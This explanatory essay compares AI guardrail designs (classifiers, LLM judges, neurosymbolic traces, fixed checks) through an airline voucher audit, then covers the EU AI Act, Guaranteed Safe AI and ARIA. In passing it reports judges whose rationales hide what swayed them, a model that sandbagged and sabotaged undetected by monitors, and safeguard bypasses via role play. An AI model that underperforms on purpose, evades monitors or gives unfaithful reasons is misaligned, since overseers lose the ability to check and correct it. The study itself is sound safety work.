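Each extra sensor can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues' networks were more than 99% accurate, measured on only 100 images. A sensor that errs 1% of the time would misread 6,000 of the 600,000 steps in their training runs. A hard shield's proof does not cover those steps, because it assumes correct readings.

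An agent may also reach a situation with no safe action left. The original shield prevents this as long as the model is right and the agent starts in the winning region. Outside that region, the construction offers no action. A probabilistic logic shield always produces an answer, which can be misleading. If accelerating, braking and turning each have a 0.1 probability of being safe, reweighting leaves the agent's strategy unchanged, and its next action has a 0.9 probability of being unsafe. The sum in the formula would be only 0.1. An engineer could therefore use a low sum as a signal to call a person, or to stop the machine if it can stop safely, as a warehouse robot usually can and an aircraft in flight can't.

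## What an auditor can learn from each kind of system

A guardrail that can make mistakes will sometimes refuse a customer wrongly, and someone then has to find out why. Suppose an airline strands a passenger overnight, and she writes, "Can I at least get a voucher for the hotel?" The agent tries to offer her one, but the guardrail blocks the offer because the policy allows compensation only if the customer asks for it. She did ask, so the verdict is wrong. When she complains a month later, an auditor opens the log and finds one of these four lines, depending on the guardrail:

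```
classifier    policy violation 0.69, threshold 0.50
judge         "The customer is upset but has not requested compensation."
trace         asked = 0.31, so false; forbid(compensate) if not asked
fixed check   reply does not match "compensation"
```

The classifier scores how likely the agent's offer is to break any rule in the policy. The trace comes from a neurosymbolic guardrail that uses a language model to decide whether `asked` is true. The fixed check is the keyword match that Hong and colleagues suggested.

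### Four audits of the same mistake

The fixed check is the easiest to reproduce, since anyone with the code and the transcript can rerun it and get the same result. The classifier's score should also be the same, apart from rounding, if the airline has kept the exact input and that version of the weights. The rule in the trace is as repeatable as the fixed check, but the value 0.31 came from a language model that the airline may have since replaced. The judge's verdict is the hardest to reproduce because LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical input.

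The fault is also easy to find in the fixed check, because the code requires one exact word. The trace narrows the search to `asked`, which has the wrong value; the rule itself is right. The classifier's score of 0.69 could mean that it missed the request, reacted to her tone or learned the policy wrongly. The auditor can test these explanations by editing the message. If replacing "voucher" with "compensation" lowers the score to 0.12, the wording probably caused the error. The judge's sentence suggests that the judge missed the request, provided the sentence describes the real cause.

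When a rule uses a single predicate, an auditor learns hardly more from the trace than from a classifier trained only to detect requests. The trace becomes more useful as the number of facts grows. If compensation also required a delay of three hours and a valid ticket, the trace would show which condition had failed, while a single score would not.

Every correction can have side effects, but some spread further than others. Adding "voucher" to the fixed check changes the verdict only for messages with that word, and the auditor can replay old conversations to find those affected, including any new mistakes. Rewording the question behind `asked` may change the value of `asked` in any conversation, but this affects only the rules that use that value. A new sentence in the judge's prompt may influence verdicts on unrelated rules, because the model reads the whole prompt every time. Retraining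 the classifier can shift every score. The airline can rerun old cases before deploying any of these changes, but this checks only the cases it has.

To contest the refusal, the passenger needs a claim that she can answer, and "Violation 0.69" doesn't give her one. The judge's sentence and the trace both contain the claim that she never asked, which she can answer by pointing to her message. An employee who reads the message can then overturn the verdict without understanding the model. The fixed check is more awkward to contest because it did exactly what the airline programmed, so she has to argue that the rule itself is wrong. With any of the four, she can object only if the airline tells her that a guardrail blocked an offer, because otherwise she sees only an agent that never offered her the voucher.

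### Which words moved the score

An auditor can get more out of a classifier than a score. Feature attribution methods divide the score among parts of the input, such as words. One popular method uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. For each word, software calculates how much the score changes when that word joins the others, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose that only "voucher" and "hotel" affect the passenger's violation score:

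```
neither word    0.90
only "hotel"    0.85
only "voucher"  0.70
both words      0.69

voucher:  ((0.70 - 0.90) + (0.69 - 0.85)) / 2 = -0.18
hotel:    ((0.85 - 0.90) + (0.69 - 0.70)) / 2 = -0.03
```

The two values add up to −0.21, the whole difference between 0.90 and 0.69. The classifier counted "voucher" as evidence that the offer was allowed but gave it too little weight, so the airline might add training examples with that word. The calculation doesn't show how the classifier represents the word's meaning. A 20-word message also has over a million combinations of words, so software works from a sample, and most of the combinations are broken sentences unlike anything in the training data.

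Attributions can look convincing even when they reveal little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, and some popular attribution methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of each picture. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race in real cases but not in the artificial cases that attribution software generates. The software then attributed the verdicts to harmless features, so a company could use this technique to hide discrimination from an auditor who relies on attributions.

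### Whether a written reason is the real one

A judge's rationale is easier to read than a list of numbers, but it may not describe what caused the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered and correctly describes how those factors produced the answer. Researchers can test part of this by changing an irrelevant detail in the input and, if the verdict changes, checking whether the explanation mentions that detail.

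In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two models choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. The labels therefore decided at least 30 of the 100 verdicts, yet no explanation mentioned them, and the models instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

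The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), covered six judges and more kinds of labels. On the factual answers, two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but their choices shifted by more than 30 percentage points. On short stories, both almost never mentioned it. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the stories, and it never mentioned the date. These judges are old by now, and they ranked texts instead of applying a safety policy, but the same test would work on an airline's judge. An auditor could change the passenger's name or fare class and see whether the verdict changes.

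Explanations may improve if the judge has to collect evidence first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries that carried true labels, false labels or meaningless badges. In their method, the judge writes notes that quote the source, can't edit them afterwards, and scores the summaries from the notes alone. They report that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. Under this method, the airline's judge would have to quote the passenger's request, or state that there is none, before deciding.

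Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives an auditor more to read. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints added, such as the user's own opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young notes that in an earlier test by Anthropic researchers, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer who sees only the answer may miss a hint's influence that an auditor could find in the full log. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

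Even in an honest chain of thought, the steps that mattered can be hard to identify. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small models after each step of a maths solution and had them finish it 50 times. If a step raised the share of runs that reached the original answer, it had helped cause that answer. In one solution, two sentences about a possible error looked equally important, but one changed nothing and the other raised the share from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. A model trained for the task did much better, but only on solutions with wrong answers. If this carries over from maths to policies, it is mildly encouraging for auditors, who mostly investigate wrong verdicts.

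Auditors may learn less from the reasoning of newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's monitors missed. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

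Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra would give worse reasons for refusing a voucher. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the company concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. Astra runs data through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worry that other companies will copy and extend this design until people can no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

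### Rudin's argument and Lipton's doubts

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can understand directly. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, the reader can't tell whether the case at hand is among the other 10%.

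Rudin also disputes the common belief that understandable models are less accurate. Her argument is mainly about data with meaningful columns, such as age. US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret, to predict whether defendants will commit new offences. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well. Her argument fits the airline's `flown` rule, but there is no column for `asked`. For raw data such as images, Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a new case with examples from training. A similar model might show the auditor which earlier requests the passenger's message resembled.

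In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton pointed out that people use "interpretable" for several different properties. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation, each part may have a meaning, or the model may come with a plausible explanation after the fact. A system can have one without the others. Lipton concluded that rule-based systems aren't inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

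Rudin and Lipton disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's favourite examples are small enough to work through by hand, and Lipton objects to calling a model interpretable just because of its type. The airline's one-word check satisfies both of them, but the 1,467 rules that Amazon's software extracted from one document don't, even though each rule has a meaning on its own.

### What a trace leaves out

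The airline's trace, like PL-Guard's, gives a value for `asked` but no reason for it. To find out why the value was 0.31, the auditor has to use attributions or written reasons. These still have all their problems, but the question is narrower. The predicate may also have learned something other than what its name suggests, as in the self-driving car's reasoning shortcuts.

Even a correct and complete rule can make a poor explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the US. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

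Arunkumar V turns this into an exact test. A reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever else is true. An explanation can help only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason:

```
reasons:  {assets}, {home}
cited:    {assets}           misses {home}, so a second refusal
cited:    {assets, home}     covers both, so a change can succeed
```

The study covers seven sets of rules, from Cedar policies to US student aid. In six of them, when a refusal had several reasons, citing only one was almost never enough to lead to success. These figures give equal weight to every possible combination of facts, so they don't show how often real applicants have this problem. When twenty language models explained refusals, 74% to 97% of explanations named a true reason, depending on the model, but the share that could lead to success ranged from 23% to 99%. The leading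 commercial models did best, and asking for every applicable rule helped most of the other models.

Fixed checks can have the same fault. The airline's cancellation tool returns an error at the first check that fails, so a passenger who hasn't logged in and has already flown the first leg is told to log in, and only then learns that the ticket can't be cancelled. A programmer could make the tool run every check and report all the failures, as long as it doesn't reveal booking details to someone who hasn't logged in. Software can list every reason for a refusal when the rules are explicit, but a classifier has no such list. A full list doesn't always help, because some facts can't be changed, such as the passenger's completed flight. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons depended on facts that the applicant couldn't reasonably change.

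### Whether people find the errors

Researchers often call logical rules interpretable without testing whether people understand them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) found 25 papers that made this claim for temporal logic, the notation that ShieldAgent also uses. None had tested the claim on people outside the research team. They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each participant saw 30 sets of rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or made any valid plan impossible.

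Participants averaged 45% correct, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve the rules, and when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Approving unsafe rules is the worst kind of error for a safety audit. People with experience in formal methods did better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the formulas into English made no detectable difference, although participants preferred it.

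Checking a single case seems easier. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), people trained in temporal logic also made errors when they read and wrote formulas. But Siu and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that participants were better at deciding whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. The easier task and their training may both have helped. An auditor with a trace has this kind of task, whereas an engineer who approves a policy in advance has to think about every case.

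Seeing how a model works can even distract people from its mistakes. In experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had about 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see a formula with only two factors were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

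Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, studied explanations from actual guardrails. Their software revises an agent's safety rules using examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Ten practitioners compared these rules with a language model that classified the same cases and explained its decisions. They rated both from 1 to 5:

| | Learned rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.97 | 3.45 |
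| Easy to improve | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The biggest difference was in how easy participants thought the guardrail would be to improve. They suggested exact edits to the rules but doubted that changing the model's prompt would affect only the intended cases, which matches the airline example. However, they already knew the correct label for each case and didn't have to find a mistake or predict a verdict. Ma and colleagues also tested their tool on only ten people, who gave the rules almost perfect marks for clarity. None of these studies measured whether people find more errors in a safety guardrail when they have its rules or traces. An experiment could test this by giving auditors the same wrong verdicts with a score, a rationale or a trace, and counting how many faults they find.

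### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets logging and explanation requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 13 requires it to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The system must also come with instructions that describe its accuracy and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.

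Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not to those for critical infrastructure.

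A chatbot that hands out hotel vouchers isn't on the list, so the stranded passenger has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The airline must still tell her she is talking to a machine, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the 2026 amendments didn't postpone this duty. If the airline used a similar guardrail in a system that screens job applicants, the high-risk requirements would probably cover the guardrail as part of that system.

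The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products. These dates apply to Articles 12 and 13. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so it may not have been postponed with the other requirements.

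None of the three articles prescribes a design. A company can satisfy much of Article 12 by storing a classifier's inputs, scores and version numbers, and Article 13 doesn't define how much transparency is enough. In practice, a trace is more useful than a score under Article 86, because an employer can take a main element of the decision straight from it, such as "The job requires five years' experience and your application shows three." With only a classifier score, someone would have to work out the reason separately. The Act doesn't clearly require the employer to list every rule that would have been enough to reject the application, so an applicant could receive a true explanation, gain two more years of experience and fail on a different rule.

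## Proposals for guaranteed safety and their critics

A shield can guarantee that a water tank never overflows because an engineer can write down everything the water might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes similar guarantees for much more powerful systems, such as an AI that drives a car or designs DNA sequences. The group of 17 behind it includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, among the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI. They argue that once a system is dangerous enough, its developer should have to show that it is safe.

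In their view, testing alone can't show this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, they say, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this overstates what the test shows, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing. Other drivers may also behave differently around such cars after the test.

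### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI against both. For an AI that designs DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would exclude sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each sequence stays below a fixed limit. The guarantee would have roughly this form:

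```
if    the world behaves as the model allows
then  for every input, the probability of a forbidden outcome is at most p
```

As with a shield, nobody has to understand the AI, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. But the guarantee depends on the first line. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the AI then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if the error rate is one in 10,000, and about 37% if it is one in 1,000.

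They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (W0–W5) | W1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | W3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | W5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification (S0–S7) | S2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | S4: logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts | S7: everything people might want in every context |
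| Verifier (V0–V10) | V2: a standard set of tests | V6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | V10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees require at least V8, where an operator can stop the search early and know how much it has left uncovered. In this scheme, the specification is at S2 for an LLM-as-a-judge, S3 for a fixed check on tool calls, and roughly S4 for PL-Guard. But PL-Guard's developers only tested it on a benchmark, which corresponds to V2.

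### ARIA's change of direction

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, the main research programme based on these ideas. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

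By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who has replaced him as director, reports in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

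ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight new projects with £22 million in funding. They will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, so they aren't evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But many of the critics' objections don't apply to software, and success there wouldn't show that the approach works for DNA or power grids.

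### Modelling the world

Proofs apply to symbols, and critics doubt that anyone can describe the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of its effects on the human body, which has tens of trillions of cells. In 2022, it was a major achievement when researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterial cell with a deliberately small genome. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals ask for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

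Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, similarly answers one critic that a specification can limit the probability of harm rather than require zero failures. This is a fair correction, but nobody can prove that a biological model is wrong in at most one case in 10,000. Someone has to estimate that figure from experiments, so the guarantee again depends partly on testing.

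They also reply that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. However, an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form that a verifier can't use. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

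Engineers can avoid predicting behaviour by using a sound over-approximation, a model that includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. For example, a self-driving car's model can allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction at any speed up to 13 metres per second, slightly faster than the best sprinters. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published defence of the proposal, asks how anyone could do this for human psychology. If the model of a chatbot's user allows every possible reaction, including dangerous ones, the verifier will have to block every answer.

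Narrower guarantees are more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If an expert lists the forbidden sequences, a fixed check can enforce the list without a model of the body. The check wouldn't stop someone from making an unlisted new virus.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could use a measurable substitute, but a capable AI might satisfy it without preventing the harm. If an airline measured harm by the number of complaints, for example, an AI could meet the specification by hiding the complaint form.

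They propose several ways around this. One is to specify safety for the whole system. Engineers can define a collision even though nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. This approach helps with physical harm but not with bad advice. Another is to write a logical specification that relies on neural networks to recognise vague concepts. A proof would then show that the AI does nothing the network labels harmful, but the network could still have learned the wrong concept, as in the self-driving car example of reasoning shortcuts.

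Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the difficulty isn't specific to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the AI should aim for. This is partly true, but a guarantee is a stronger claim and so needs a better definition. A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings, for example, doesn't claim to have proved that its answers are harmless.

Some software tasks come with a specification. When an AI translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, the new program should behave the same as the old one. A verifier can check this without a definition of harm, although "the same" can be hard to define when the programs have very different structures.

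### Hardware, people and the deployed system

A proof about software usually assumes that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. Such a proof also doesn't cover an employee who gives away a password. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't see whether the company's server is running the program in the proof.

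Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with simple verified sensors and chips that reveal tampering, then combining them into larger systems. Ammann treats the link between a proof and the actual system as an open problem. She points to techniques such as confidential computing, which protects the software running on a remote machine and can identify it, but says these techniques need further work.

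These gaps rule out an unconditional guarantee, but proofs can still make systems much harder to attack. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used formally verified components on real machines, including a helicopter that carries people. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by a red team.

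The proposal also calls for monitoring that detects when the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likes monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The critic overlooks that the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Monitoring can show when the proof no longer applies, as a leak alarm would for the water tank.

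### Whether AI will make proofs cheap

Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. The original version of seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a separate program of a few hundred lines can check each proof the AI finds. They also expect costs to fall over time, since developers could reuse specifications for new systems.

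Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Lahiri reports that coding agents have made proofs far easier to construct. In his staged experiment on Python programs, a leading model proved 70% of the correct programs and refuted 46% of the buggy ones, while less capable models did much worse. But the programs had a median length of only seven lines. Most of the wrong verdicts came from incorrect assumptions about which inputs the program had to handle, so better proof search wouldn't have prevented them.

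People therefore still have to check specifications and assumptions, even when proofs become easier to produce. ARIA is funding tools for this, and it will need them because Siu and colleagues found that people often approve unsafe formal rules.

Critics add that AI would have to help build the world models, and that dangerous AI may already exist by the time it can. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it can write proofs without learning much about the outside world. Such a system would be safer, but it couldn't supply the missing biological knowledge.

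Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks that companies that relied on verified tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. Another commenter on the published defence thinks most of the plan is immature, but that its proposals for securing software are worth keeping. ARIA has since chosen to focus on securing software.

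### The claim that robust guardrails are impossible

Some researchers, including Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argue that no guardrail can ever be fully robust. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST presents the result as proof that some prompt will always get past an AI's guardrails.

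Vassilev's 2025 preprint gives the details. It assumes an ideal AI that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence. A checker confirms a statement only if it has a proof. The argument then has four steps:

1. Consider the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of up to *n* bits, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
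2. Suppose the checker can confirm the statement for at least one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it.
3. This search program can be very short. If *n* is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same however large *n* is.
4. For a large enough *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would therefore print a prompt that no such program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt.

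This proof is about the length of programs, but a guardrail only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would never let a harmful one through, even though it couldn't prove these statements either. The search in the second step also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow from the proof.

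A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. It includes the case where short programs can print every forbidden prompt, which makes the statement false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm the statement as support for the theorem, even though a checker is supposed to reject false statements.

Vassilev applies his result to neurosymbolic systems and to rules that control agents' actions. But a finite rule can hold for infinitely many inputs. For example, the airline's check on flown flights gives the same result no matter how the prompt is worded.

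The article is more convincing about guardrails that interpret language, though its examples support the claim better than its theorem does. For example, a request to show how people break banks' encryption could be about history, academic research or an actual attack. Attackers can also hide requests in poems or role play. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails and limiting the damage when they fail, which is sensible even without the proof.

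Other impossibility arguments have similar limits. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey impossibility theorems and conclude that some rule out 100% guarantees of security, but that others are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a particular way. The paper also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that an AI may be safe even if the chosen logic contains no proof that it is.

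These theorems rule out a verifier that correctly classifies every AI as safe or unsafe. A gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every system correctly, because it can approve only those it can prove safe and reject the rest. Engineers can also design systems to make such proofs easier. But the gatekeeper will still reject some safe systems, and if it rejects too many useful ones, companies will have a strong incentive to bypass it.
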